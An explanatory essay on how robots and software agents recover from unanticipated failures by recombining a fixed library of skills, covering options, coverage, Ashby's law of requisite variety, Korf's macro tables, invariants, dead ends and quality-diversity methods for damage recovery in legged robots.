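# Recovering from unanticipated failures by recombining a library of skills

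## What a skill library is and why recombining it might cover unlisted failures

A skill library is a finite collection of behaviours that a robot or software agent stores and can run in different orders. One skill might open a drawer, and another might pick up whatever lies in front of the gripper. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards) build these libraries mainly so that an agent need not learn every task from scratch, and people who build language-model agents now do the same. A library might also help an agent recover from failures. Designers can prepare for the failures they list, but they cannot list them all. Because a few skills can run in many orders, one of those orders might deal with a failure that nobody listed.

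*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives a small example of this working. A robot was aligning a T-shaped block when the experimenters shut a door that had to be open. The robot's software continually estimates whether certain facts about the scene, called predicates, are true or false, and "the door is open" had just become false. When the software checked the predicates, its plan no longer applied, so it called an ordinary planner, which returned two skills the robot already had, opening the door and then aligning the block. The robot was not retrained, and the demonstrations had shown block alignment only as part of a longer task.

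That test was easy, though, because an existing skill could directly undo the disturbance. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes messier failures, such as a pencil lying across the rim of a box so that the lid will not close, or a ring that was released at an angle and caught on the tip of its peg. Trying the task again often leaves the obstruction in place. The robot looks for a recovery skill that fits, such as "push the stuck ring down", and if none fits or the attempt fails, a human operator demonstrates one. How well a skill library covers unlisted failures therefore depends on how many are like the door and how many are like a pencil that no stored skill can move.

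### Skills, composition and the selector

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave a definition of a skill that later work still uses. They called it an *option*, and it has three parts:

- a starting set I (their term is "initiation set"), which contains the states in which the option is available;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
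- a stopping condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

An agent can take the option in any state in I. It draws an action from π, which leads to a new state. The option then either stops, with the probability β assigns to that state, or continues with another action. In their example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, the stopping condition is that the door is open, and the starting set contains only states with a door. A single basic action also counts as an option that always lasts one step.

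A skill can stop without succeeding. Sutton and colleagues describe a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger, using a policy that makes sense only while the charger is in sight. The option stops when the robot has docked or when the charger drops out of view. Options may also have time limits. Whatever called the skill therefore has to check separately how it ended. In the 1999 definition, an option's starting set specifies only where the option is available, but the useful set for recovery is the narrower set of states from which the skill succeeds.

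*Composition* means running skills one after another, or inside one another, to get an effect that no single skill has. For two options a and b, Sutton and colleagues define the composition ab as running a until it stops and then b until it stops, skipping b if a ends outside b's starting set. Mathematically, ab is still an option when b is skipped, but a real robot can leave the job half done because the second skill never ran, even though the first passed its own test.

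A *selector* decides which skill runs next. It can be a lookup table, a planner, a language model or what Sutton and colleagues call a policy over options. Each time an option stops, that policy picks another from those available in the current state.

Nearly the same definition applies to software agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, defines a skill as having an applicability condition, a policy, a termination condition and an interface through which other code can call it. It explains that an agent needs the applicability condition to tell when a skill applies, and that skills cannot compose without a termination condition because the caller would not know when to resume. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), both conditions are plain English sentences that a language model checks against the current situation, and a separate selection policy chooses among the skills. Conditions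 in plain English are easy to write, but the starting set then depends on how the model interprets a sentence.

### Recovery and coverage

*Recovery* means getting from a state in which the current plan has failed to one from which the agent can complete the task. The agent need not put everything back as it was. Liu and colleagues' check requires only that the scene be ready for another attempt, so objects may be in new positions.

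*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery as reaching a state from which the robot's planner can reach the original goal using the skills and predicates it already has. Whether a state counts as recovered therefore depends on the planner, skills and predicates as well as the state itself. For example, a robot that has freed its gripper while the drawer is still shut has recovered if it has a drawer-opening skill that its planner can use, but not if it lacks that skill.

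*Coverage* is the share of failures, weighted by how often they occur, from which the library and its selector together recover. If p(f) is the share of all failures that are of kind f, and r(f) is the probability of recovering from that kind, then

coverage = Σ p(f) × r(f), summed over every kind of failure.

Coverage depends on how often each kind of failure occurs, so a library that handles nine kinds out of ten has a coverage of only 40% if the tenth accounts for 60% of failures. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers use "coverage" in much the same way, and they separate two reasons for a shortfall: the mechanism can fail on a fault it was meant to handle, or the faults that occur can differ from those the designers assumed. Composition is supposed to help with the second, which is also harder to measure because nobody knows p(f) or r(f) for an unlisted failure beforehand.

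### How much variety a small library can supply

Mathematical work relevant to whether a few skills might cover many failures predates robot skill libraries. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby describes a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. Both can see a table of outcomes. D picks a row, R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. R's goal is to get the same good outcome every time.

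Ashby first considers tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so R cannot get the same outcome for two different disturbances by making the same move. Suppose there are nine rows, one for each disturbance, and three columns, one for each of R's moves. R can at best keep the outcome constant for three rows, by using a new column each time. On the fourth row it must reuse a column, which produces a new outcome. By the same argument, nine disturbances and three moves leave at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, whichever moves R chooses.

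*Variety* is Ashby's name for the number of distinguishable possibilities, and he usually takes its logarithm. Division then becomes subtraction, which gives the law of requisite variety:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Now take a library of 4 skills facing 64 disturbances, each of which needs its own response. In base-2 logarithms the disturbances have a variety of 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64. The skills, used one at a time, have 2 bits. At least 6 − 2 = 4 bits remain uncontrolled, which means at least 16 different outcomes where the designer wanted one. Running the skills in sequence changes the sum:

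| Skills per response | Number of responses | Response variety | Least outcome variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 4 bits (16 outcomes) |
| 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 bits | 2 bits (4 outcomes) |
| 3 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 6 bits | 0 bits (1 outcome) |

Sequences of three skills could in principle leave nothing uncontrolled, without adding a skill to the library. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with length, and the same library gives 4¹⁰ sequences of ten skills, a little over a million.

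However, the bound only limits how well R can do and doesn't guarantee that R can reach that limit. Another of Ashby's tables has five disturbances and four responses. With it, R can always force outcome *a*, can force *b* only against some disturbances, and can never get *c*, which isn't in the table. The numbers of disturbances and responses are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine which outcomes R can force. Likewise, 64 sequences may not produce 64 useful effects, since many may end in the same state or fail to finish.

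The floor can also be too high. An exercise in Ashby's book has a butler waiting for one of three guests. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B gin or brandy, and Mr C red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can please any of the guests with just the gin and the sherry, because sherry suits both men. Ashby's extended version of the law allows for this. If the same outcome can occur up to k times in a column, the floor drops by a further log k. Failures often share a remedy in this way. For example, opening the door works no matter who shut it.

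Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, go further and reject the popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances. Their counterexample is a bacterium with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, which are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poison. The example is a good reason not to read the 64-disturbance sum as a description of real failures. But the bacterium's method depends on making many blind moves, which a robot holding a glass usually can't do safely.

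### What a system can do and what it will do

The table above counts the sequences that the library makes available. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do in operation. Their example is a heating system that has enough power to warm a room in a blizzard, but whose settings never let it run at full power. They hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety, which seems right because a response that never happens cannot cancel a disturbance. A skill library supplies intrinsic variety, which becomes effective variety only with a working selector.

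Limited information can reduce effective variety. Ashby showed that a regulator cannot regulate beyond its capacity as a channel of communication. Suppose the selector in the worked example can sort the 64 disturbances into only 8 groups and must commit to a whole sequence at the start. If it follows a fixed rule, it will use at most 8 of its 64 sequences. That is 3 bits of response, so at least 3 bits of outcome variety remain, and adding skills would not lower that minimum. (A selector that looks again after each skill can do better because it gains information as it goes.) *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the same point into a design rule for language-model agents, which are limited by the variety of their outputs or the variety of situations they can tell apart, whichever is smaller.

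A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows the gap at the scale of a city. It hit nearly a third of the city and darkened traffic lights across major corridors. Waymo's driverless taxis had a skill for treating a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested a confirmation check before proceeding. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

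The designers had foreseen a dark traffic signal, but apparently not thousands at once, all handled through one confirmation process that had coped with smaller outages. Waymo's software fix was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. As the company describes it, this changes the decision to use the driving skill but not the skill itself.

### Two positions

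One view is that combining a modest set of good skills is enough by itself to recover from most unlisted failures. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) has perhaps the clearest statement of the optimism behind this view. It compares basic skills to keys and their combinations to chords, and says that a small set of learned options gives an agent "a potentially enormous number of combined options" with no further learning. Its chords blend the aims of several skills at once instead of running the skills in sequence, but the number of possible behaviours multiplies in a similar way. The paper also warns that combining the behaviours themselves can fail completely to achieve the common goal, which is why it combines the reward signals behind them. Its claim is about how many behaviours are available, and a person or system still has to choose which combination to use.

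The rival view is that composition shifts the difficulty to choosing which skills to combine. Sutton and colleagues had already remarked that even when a robot has ready-made controllers for moving its joints, picking up objects and searching visually, coordinating them may still be hard. Wang and colleagues argue that a compact set of tools, flexibly composed, may achieve more than a larger set used rigidly, but also that great variety brings a "selection cost". In the worked example, picking one of 4 skills takes 2 bits of choice, and picking one of 64 sequences takes 6. If exactly one sequence works, a random pick finds it one time in 64, or about one time in a million with ten-skill sequences. As the number of possible sequences grows, finding a working one becomes harder at the same rate, unless many sequences work or something narrows the options.

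Li and colleagues come closest to uniting the two views. They claim that their robot generalises to a combinatorial number of unseen failures by recomposing what it has learned, which sounds like the first view. But they also say that recovery skills and failure detectors are not enough. A robot that has learned to open a drawer after a failed grasp must also work out, in a new situation, that it should first put down what it is holding. A planner works that out in their system, as one did when the door closed on the T-shaped block, so neither robot shows that composition is enough by itself.

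An experiment could test whether coverage depends mostly on recombining skills or on choosing them well by keeping the library fixed and changing the selector. If it depends mostly on recombination, a crude selector should lose little coverage, and adding skills should help even without a better selector. If it depends mostly on selection, coverage should rise and fall with how well the selector chooses, and new skills may add little until the selector improves.

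The answer affects how agents can carry out long tasks, in which some failure is nearly certain. If a stored rule that maps each kind of failure to a sequence of skills covers enough failures, an agent can keep going without having to work out which actions would lead to its goal when something fails. Its designers could also read the rule beforehand to see what the agent would do. If no such rule is good enough, the agent must search for a way to reach its goal whenever an unlisted failure occurs, by combining skills from the library.

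## Counting what a fixed set of skills can reach

A library of 4 skills has 256 four-skill sequences, but many of them may fail to finish or end in the same state, so a designer can't use that number to determine how many failures the library can handle. It is more useful to count the failed states from which the robot can run at least one sequence that ends at the goal. These states are the library's *reach*. Even a perfect selector cannot recover from a state outside the reach, so coverage cannot exceed the reach.

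### A hammer in a drawer

A robot has to pick up a hammer that lies in a drawer. The drawer may be closed, a block may stand in the gripper's path to the hammer, and the hand may already be full of something else. Each fault is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 starting states. The robot has four skills:

- *put-down* needs a full hand, and empties it;
- *open* needs an empty hand and a closed drawer, and opens the drawer;
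- *push* needs an empty hand and a block in the way, and clears the block;
- *pick* needs an empty hand, an open drawer and a clear path, and ends with the hammer in the hand.

We can find the reach by working backwards from the goal. *Pick* reaches the goal from the one state with no faults. The three states with a single fault are one skill away from that state. Three more states have two faults, and one has all three. That makes 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the library covers every starting state.

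| Faults present | A sequence that works |
|---|---|
| none | pick |
| hand full | put-down, pick |
| drawer closed | open, pick |
| block in the way | push, pick |
| hand full, drawer closed | put-down, open, pick |
| hand full, block in the way | put-down, push, pick |
| drawer closed, block in the way | open, push, pick |
| all three | put-down, open, push, pick |

A simple selector is enough here. It goes down the list *put-down, open, push*, runs each skill whose fault is present, and finishes with *pick*. In general, if there are n independent faults and each has its own fix, n + 1 skills cover 2ⁿ states. For ten faults, 11 skills cover 1,024 states, and for twenty, 21 skills cover just over a million.

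From the state with all three faults, only 2 of the 256 four-skill sequences can run to the end. *Put-down* has to come first because the other skills need an empty hand. *Open* and *push* can follow in either order, and *pick* has to come last. With ten faults, there are about 285 billion eleven-skill sequences. If emptying the hand must still come first and the other fixes can go in any order, 362,880 of those sequences work from the state with all ten faults, or about one in 790,000. A selector without a list to follow would have to search for one of them.

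The figure of 2ⁿ also overstates the library's practical coverage, because most of the combinations are rare. Suppose that each of ten faults is present 5% of the time, independently of the rest. Of the 1,023 states with something wrong, 1,013 have two or more faults, but they account for only about 21% of failures. In the other 79%, a single fix would have been enough. The designer still has to anticipate each individual fault, such as a closed drawer, but doesn't have to list combinations such as "closed drawer and full hand".

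Now suppose that a lock may hold the hammer to the bottom of the drawer, and the robot has no skill for unlocking it. This doubles the number of states to 16, and the robot can recover only from the 8 in which the lock is open. Allowing sequences of a hundred skills instead of four doesn't help, because no skill in the library affects the lock. Each further fault of this kind halves the share of states from which the robot can recover.

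Suppose there is no lock, but pushing the block while the drawer is closed wedges the block against the drawer and jams it permanently. The order of these two skills made no difference before, but now *push, open* is a dead end, while *open, push* still works. The reach is still all 8 states, but a selector that always pushes first fails in the two that have both a closed drawer and a block.

Some claims about composition are based on the number of tasks an agent can solve, rather than the number of places it can reach. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how an agent can combine solved tasks with "and", "or" and "not", and describes the result as a "super-exponential explosion" in the agent's abilities. Three base tasks are enough to tell eight rooms apart, and someone could ask the agent to reach any of 2⁸ = 256 sets of those rooms, but the number of rooms is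 still eight.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that when each action's outcome is certain, the solutions to all these tasks follow from the solutions to two: the task in which every goal counts as success and the task in which none does. The other base tasks are redundant, and learning them did not improve performance in the experiments. When outcomes are uncertain, these two solutions may not be enough, and the agent may need a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of goals. One reason is that the best way to reach "room A or room B" may be to head somewhere that leaves both likely, which may not be the best way to reach either room alone.

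### Korf's macro tables

Unlike the fixes in the hammer example, basic actions often undo what earlier actions achieved. Nobody knows how to solve Rubik's Cube one piece at a time without moving pieces that are already in place, and Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, observes that every published solution disturbs them at least temporarily. It also isn't obvious which moves make progress. Korf tried four natural measures on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, such as the number of pieces already in place, and none gave a useful estimate of how many moves remained.

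Korf's solution was to store macros, sequences of basic moves that a solver uses as single moves. A macro may disturb pieces already in place while it runs, but by the end it has put them back and placed one more. Korf arranged the macros in a table with a column for each piece, in a fixed order, and a row for each position the piece might occupy.

His main example is the eight-puzzle, a 3×3 frame with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. In the solved state the tiles run clockwise from 1 in the top left corner, with the empty square in the centre. The solver places the empty square first and then the tiles in order. One of Korf's worked solutions goes like this:

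1. The empty square is in the bottom right corner. The macro for that position makes two slides and brings it to the centre.
2. Tile 1 is in the top middle. A four-slide macro takes it to its corner and returns the empty square to the centre.
3. Tile 2 is in the bottom left corner, and its macro has ten slides. The second slide pushes tile 1 out of its corner and the ninth puts it back.
4. Tiles 3 and 4 happen to be in place, so the solver does nothing.
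5. Tile 5 is in the bottom left corner and takes twelve slides.
6. Tile 6 is now in the bottom left corner and takes four. Tiles 7 and 8 must then be in place as well.

The solution takes 32 slides. At each step the solver looks up where one piece is and ignores the pieces that come later in the order.

A few macros can cover many states because the number of macros is a sum over the columns, while the number of states is a product. The empty square can be in 8 wrong positions. Once it is in place, tile 1 can be in 7 wrong positions, tile 2 in 6, and so on down to 2 for tile 6, which gives 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 macros. Counting states adds the correct position for each piece, so there are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440 of them. Roughly, if n pieces can each be in k positions, kn macros cover kⁿ states. Korf (1983), in *Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators*,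 proves the multiplication rule for puzzles in which every state can be reached from every other and no move merges two states into one.

| Puzzle | Stored macros | States | Average solution, in basic moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-a-Dot | 7 | 128 | 7.50 |
| Eight-puzzle | 35 | 181,440 | 39.78 |
| 2×2×2 cube | 75 | 3,674,160 | 27.00 |
| 3×3×3 cube | 238 | about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 86.38 |

Think-a-Dot, a toy in which falling marbles flip two-way gates, is the closest of these to the hammer. Each gate is either right or wrong and needs at most one macro. (The toy has eight gates, but the first seven settle the eighth.)

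In his 1983 thesis, Korf cut the table for the 2×2×2 cube from 75 macros to 33 by giving each piece's position and orientation separate columns, but the average solution grew from 27 moves to 38.60. Long solutions matter more to a robot than to a puzzle program because a robot's moves can fail. If each basic move worked 99% of the time, a run of 86 would succeed only about 42% of the time.

Korf's tables are close to the best case for a skill library. The solver never searches, because Korf's learning program has already filled the table, which took less than 15 minutes of computer time for the full cube. The table is guaranteed to solve every solvable state, including those nobody has examined. Whether a robot's library can have such a table depends on how its skills interact.

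### The condition behind the tables

Korf called the condition *serial decomposability*. Describe a state by a list of variables, s₁ to sₙ, such as the positions of the pieces. A move is serially decomposable if its effect on each variable depends only on that variable and the ones before it in the list:

f(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = (f₁(s₁), f₂(s₁, s₂), …, fₙ(s₁, …, sₙ)).

One order has to work for all the moves. On Rubik's Cube any order works, since where a twist sends a piece depends only on where that piece was and how it was turned. In the eight-puzzle a tile can move only if the empty square is next to it, so the empty square has to come first. In the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, each disk can move only if the smaller ones are out of its way, so the only order that works is smallest to largest. One order also works for the hammer's three fixes, as long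 as the hand comes before the drawer and the block.

Whether a workable order of the variables exists depends on how the task is described as well as on the task itself. In the eight-puzzle, no order of the variables works if they are the squares and their values are the tiles on them. A designer who picks the wrong predicates for a robot could likewise conclude that it needs a separate response for every situation.

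Katz and Tahir, in *Towards Automated Discovery of God-Like Folk Algorithms for Rubik's Cube*, show how large a table can get without Korf's ordering. Their rules match patterns of coloured squares instead of placing pieces in a fixed order, and they prove that their method always builds a table that solves every state. For the 2×2×2 cube, the number of rules was less than 10% of the number of states. This is a saving, but 10% of 3.7 million is still 370,000, compared with Korf's 75 macros. Katz and Tahir also wanted short solutions, which Korf's tables do not provide. Their method does not yet scale to the full cube.

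Korf proved that a macro table exists whenever a problem is serially decomposable. His introduction also calls the condition necessary, but he proves only that it is sufficient. Bylander (1992) points out in *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* that the condition also requires that no move lead from a solvable state to an unsolvable one. In the jamming drawer example, pushing the block against a closed drawer is such a move, yet the order hand, drawer, block still covers all eight starting states. A library that doesn't meet the condition may therefore still have a small table.

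Bylander proved that deciding whether a set of moves fails to be serially decomposable is NP-complete, even when the order is given, so no known method answers the question quickly in every case. Deciding whether a whole problem is serially decomposable is PSPACE-complete, as is planning in general. In the worst case, then, finding out whether a table can replace planning is as hard as planning itself.

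The macros can be hard to find even when a problem passes the test, because Bylander also showed that any solvable instance of a PSPACE problem can be turned into a serially decomposable one.

These are worst cases, and Korf could see the right order for each of his puzzles by inspection. Chalasani and Etzioni's *Detecting and Exploiting Decomposability in Update Graphs* gives a fast test for one kind of world model that a program can learn efficiently. The test checks for the cube's stricter property, that each variable changes independently of all the others. Most robot tasks would probably fail it, since a robot can't start many of its skills while its hand is full.

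### What no sequence can change

The shut lock in the hammer example is an *invariant*, a property that stays the same whichever skills the robot runs. Other invariants can be much harder to spot.

In January 1880 a dentist named Charles Pevey offered a set of teeth worth $25 to anyone who could solve a sliding puzzle with 15 tiles in a 4×4 box. All the tiles were in order except 14 and 15, which were swapped. Nobody won, and in *Detecting Unsolvability Based on Separating Functions*, Christen, Eriksson and colleagues (2022) give a short proof that the puzzle is unsolvable. They count the pairs of tiles that are in the wrong order along a path that snakes through the box row by row. Sliding a tile along the path doesn't change the count. Any other slide moves a tile past 2, 4 or 6 others, which changes the count by an even number. The puzzle starts with one wrong pair and the solution has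 none, so no series of slides can solve it.

By the same argument, the arrangements fall into two equal halves, and no sequence of moves leads from one half to the other. Korf's eight-puzzle therefore has 181,440 reachable states rather than 9! = 362,880.

Simon Fraser University's *The Fundamental Theorem of Cubology* gives three invariants of Rubik's Cube. The number of two-piece swaps needed to put the corners back in place and the number needed for the edges are always both even or both odd. The clockwise twists of the corners, counted in thirds of a turn, always add up to a multiple of three. The number of flipped edges is always even. A cube taken apart and reassembled at random meets these conditions with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so it is solvable one time in twelve. A cube with only two corners swapped looks nearly finished but cannot be solved, because it breaks the first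 condition.

Adding a new kind of move can make arrangements reachable that no sequence of the existing moves can reach. *Parity Property of Hexagonal Sliding Puzzles* (2022) reports that in puzzles with square tiles, removing a second tile makes every arrangement solvable, with very few exceptions. A robot working on Pevey's puzzle would therefore benefit more from a skill for lifting a tile out of the box than from any further planning with slides. The designer would first have to realise that an invariant was blocking the robot, and that it had not simply failed to find the right sequence.

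Christen and colleagues turned the parity proof into a general test. They look for a function that has one value in every state the agent can reach from the start and a different value at the goal. Such a function exists for every unsolvable task, but finding it is as hard as planning in general, so their program tries only simple functions, mainly parity counts over pairs of facts. It proved all 20 sliding-tile tasks in a benchmark unsolvable. Aidos, which won a 2016 competition for detecting unsolvable tasks, proved 10 of them unsolvable. But in most of the other domains the new program found no such function, and Aidos did better overall. A task may still be unsolvable if the program finds no such function, so a library builder could use the test to confirm a limit but not to rule one out.

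### States with no way back

The lock was shut before the robot started, but the robot jams the drawer itself. Planning researchers call the jammed state a *dead end*, which *The FF Planning System* (2011) defines as a reachable state from which no sequence of actions achieves the goal. Dead ends are a particular danger in recovery, because the robot has already departed from its plan and may be trying actions to see what works.

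An agent that can undo each of its actions has no dead ends if the goal was reachable at the start, because it can always go back and begin again. According to *The FF Planning System*, a program can check quickly whether every action has an inverse. The check is stricter than necessary, because some tasks without inverse actions also have no dead ends. The original hammer library has no skill for closing the drawer or putting the block back, yet it has no dead ends. Think-a-Dot has none either, because dropping more marbles can always undo the last one, though no single marble can.

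A planner can also look for dead ends while it plans. One method that takes little computation is to assume that actions never make anything false. If the goal is out of reach even then, the state is certainly a dead end. The method detects the jammed drawer, because no skill makes a jammed drawer openable again. It misses the dead end when a robot has two parts to mend and one strip of tape, because in the simplified problem the tape never runs out.

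In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2011) examined 30 standard planning domains and proved that this method recognises every dead end in 24 of them. This is encouraging, but people designed those domains to test planners, and a kitchen or warehouse may contain more things that run out or break.

Dead ends are generally hard to recognise, and *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) notes that recognising them is NP-complete in many environments. It reports that a search moving one step at a time ran into dead ends in 18 instances and went through 4,431 positions as a result. A search that jumped between subgoals about eight steps apart ran into them in 3. Longer steps, such as skills, may therefore help a search avoid some dead ends. But a planner that enters a dead end wastes only computing time and can back out, while a robot that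 enters one can no longer complete its task.

### When a small library covers many combinations

A library of n + 1 skills covers all 2ⁿ combinations of n faults if the faults are independent, each fault has a fix, the fixes do not undo one another, and the robot meets no dead ends.

"Independent" here means that each fix works whichever other faults are present, provided the fixes before it in the order have been made. It doesn't depend on how often faults occur together. For example, a drawer that is always closed when the hand is full is no harder to deal with than one closed at random.

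Faults can also be only partly independent. If every pair among ten faults needed its own fix, the library would grow by 45 skills, from 11 to 56, which is still far fewer than the 1,024 possible states. If every combination needed its own response, the library would grow as fast as the number of states, and composing skills would save nothing.

Fixes that undo one another are the easiest problem to repair, because Korf's macros restore whatever they disturb. Making each skill change only one fact does not solve the problem. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that planning with such actions is as hard as planning in general, because each action can still depend on many facts that other actions change. The same paper describes Burton, a planner that picks one action at a time without working out a whole plan. Burton avoids the difficulty by requiring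 that its designers supply an order in which it can achieve its goals and that every action be reversible.

A builder can examine the existing skills for conflicts and dead ends, even if a complete check isn't feasible, but nobody can confirm beforehand that a fault missing from the list has a fix. If the robot hasn't encountered a fault like the lock before, reordering the four skills won't open it, and the robot has to learn a fifth skill or get help.

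## Choosing skills that leave several ways to do the same thing

The hammer library has only one skill for each fix, so the robot has no alternative if a skill stops working. Suppose that damage to the robot disables each skill with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. From the state with all three faults, the robot has to run four skills, and the chance that all four still work is only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. If the library has two skills for each effect, the chance that at least one still works for every effect is (1 − 0.2²)⁴ ≈ 85%. With three skills for each effect, it is about 97%.

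This gain depends on the alternatives failing separately. If the gripper breaks, a second way to open the drawer doesn't help if it also needs the gripper. A designer therefore has to decide how large the skills should be, how much they should differ, and how many alternatives to keep. Much of the evidence comes from walking robots with damaged legs. A six-legged robot can walk in many ways, and an experimenter can easily lock or remove a leg.

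### Keeping the best gait of each kind

An ordinary optimisation program looks for the single fastest gait. A *quality-diversity* program looks for a collection of gaits that differ from one another, each of them fast for its kind. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, describe a common method, MAP-Elites. The designer picks a few measurements that describe a behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The program then works as follows:

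1. It tries random controller settings in a simulator and finds the grid cell that each resulting behaviour belongs to.
2. It stores the settings if the cell is empty or if they perform better than the ones already there.
3. It picks some stored settings at random, alters them slightly, tests the result and goes back to step 2.

The resulting archive holds at most one behaviour per cell. A slow gait stays in the archive as long as no faster gait falls in the same cell. Slow gaits can be useful after damage, because the fastest gaits of an intact robot may all depend on the same leg.

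In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a recovery method, Intelligent Trial and Error, on such an archive. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors and a controller with 36 settings. They described a gait by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five possible values per leg from 0 to 100%. This gave the archive 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and the program filled about 13,000 of them.

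After damage, the robot runs the most promising gait and measures its speed, without first diagnosing what broke. If the gait is slower than predicted, the robot lowers its estimates for that gait and for similar ones nearby in the grid, so one bad trial can rule out a family of gaits that rely on the broken leg. The search ends when a gait's measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed the robot still predicts for any gait in the archive.

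| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial and error (m/s, median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, the robot typically needed 8 trials and about a minute to recover. The same method worked on a robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage, usually in under 30 seconds. When Cully and colleagues ran a standard version of the search directly on the 36 controller settings, without the archive, it found no gait that worked.

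The archive came from simulations of an undamaged robot, so the method recovered from damage that the archive's makers had not prepared for. However, it chose one stored gait and repeated it rather than combining skills.

### From many versions of one skill to many skills

Intelligent Trial and Error supplies thousands of versions of a single skill, walking fast in a straight line. A damaged robot that has to leave a building must also turn and avoid obstacles. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues developed Reset-free Trial and Error for such tasks. Its archive contains short movements that end in different places, and the robot runs them in sequence.

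A tree search chooses each movement by sampling many possible sequences, estimating how well each would go, and returning the first movement of the most promising one. The robot makes that movement, compares where it ended up with where the simulator predicted, and corrects its predictions for similar movements. Then it searches again from its new position. "Reset-free" means nobody has to carry the robot back to a starting point between trials.

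In one simulated test, a wheeled robot with 331 stored movements had its right wheel running at half the commanded speed. It needed about 22 movements to reach each target when it corrected its predictions, compared with 32 when it used the same planner without correcting them. A real six-legged robot also recovered most of its ability to walk.

Both methods assume that some of the intact robot's behaviours still work after the damage. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that this often holds for robots with more parts than they need, because a behaviour that doesn't use the broken part has much the same result. But their archive keeps only one movement for reaching each place. If that movement depends on the broken leg, the robot must get there indirectly by combining other movements.

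### Building walks out of leg movements

Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Quality-Diversity for Online Damage Recovery*, combined the two kinds of variety in a method called Hierarchical Trial and Error. It has three archives, one above another:

- The bottom layer contains one-second movements of a single leg. It sorts them by the height of the movement, the distance the leg swings and the timing of its cycle.
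- The middle layer contains one-second walks, each made of six leg movements, one per leg. It sorts them by how far the robot travels forwards and sideways and how far it turns.
- The top layer contains three-second walks, each made of three one-second walks. It sorts them by where the robot ends up, on a grid of 100 × 100 positions.

The program fills the layers from the bottom up, so each new walk reuses movements that are already in the archive below.

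The alternatives come from the middle layer, which also sorts its one-second walks by the legs they use. A leg counts as used if it touches the ground more than 30% of the time, so six legs give 2⁶ = 64 patterns. Half of these leave any given leg unused, though some patterns are impossible, such as the one that uses no legs. A three-second walk specifies only the displacement and turn for each of its three parts, so if the left middle leg jams, the robot can keep the same route and switch to one-second walks that barely use that leg.

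Storing the same variety in a single layer would take 100 × 100 × 64 = 640,000 cells. Allard and colleagues built this "flat" archive for comparison. It held 72,528 walks on average, but they ended in only about 2,530 different positions. The hierarchy's top layer held 2,981 walks, each ending in a different position. (These counts leave out the two lower layers, so they don't compare total storage.)

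In the test, a robot navigated a simulated maze with seven kinds of damage to its legs. In six, one leg was stuck in the air, and in the seventh, both middle legs were. Two of the three baselines were versions of Reset-free Trial and Error, one with a small archive that kept a single walk per position and one with the large flat archive. The third, APROL, chose among 21 small archives, each trained with one or two damaged legs. A tree search planned the route in every case.

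| Method | Faster runs (25th percentile) | Median | Slower runs (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Trial and Error | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Reset-free, small archive | 22 | 28 | 40 |
| Reset-free, large flat archive | 26 | 32 | 39 |
| APROL | 34 | 39 | 48 |
| Hierarchical, with the damage known | 16 | 19 | 24 |

Allard and colleagues report a 20% reduction in the number of three-second actions needed to finish the maze in the most challenging scenarios, from 40 in the slower runs to 32. The reduction is 18% compared with the large flat archive, which needed 39.

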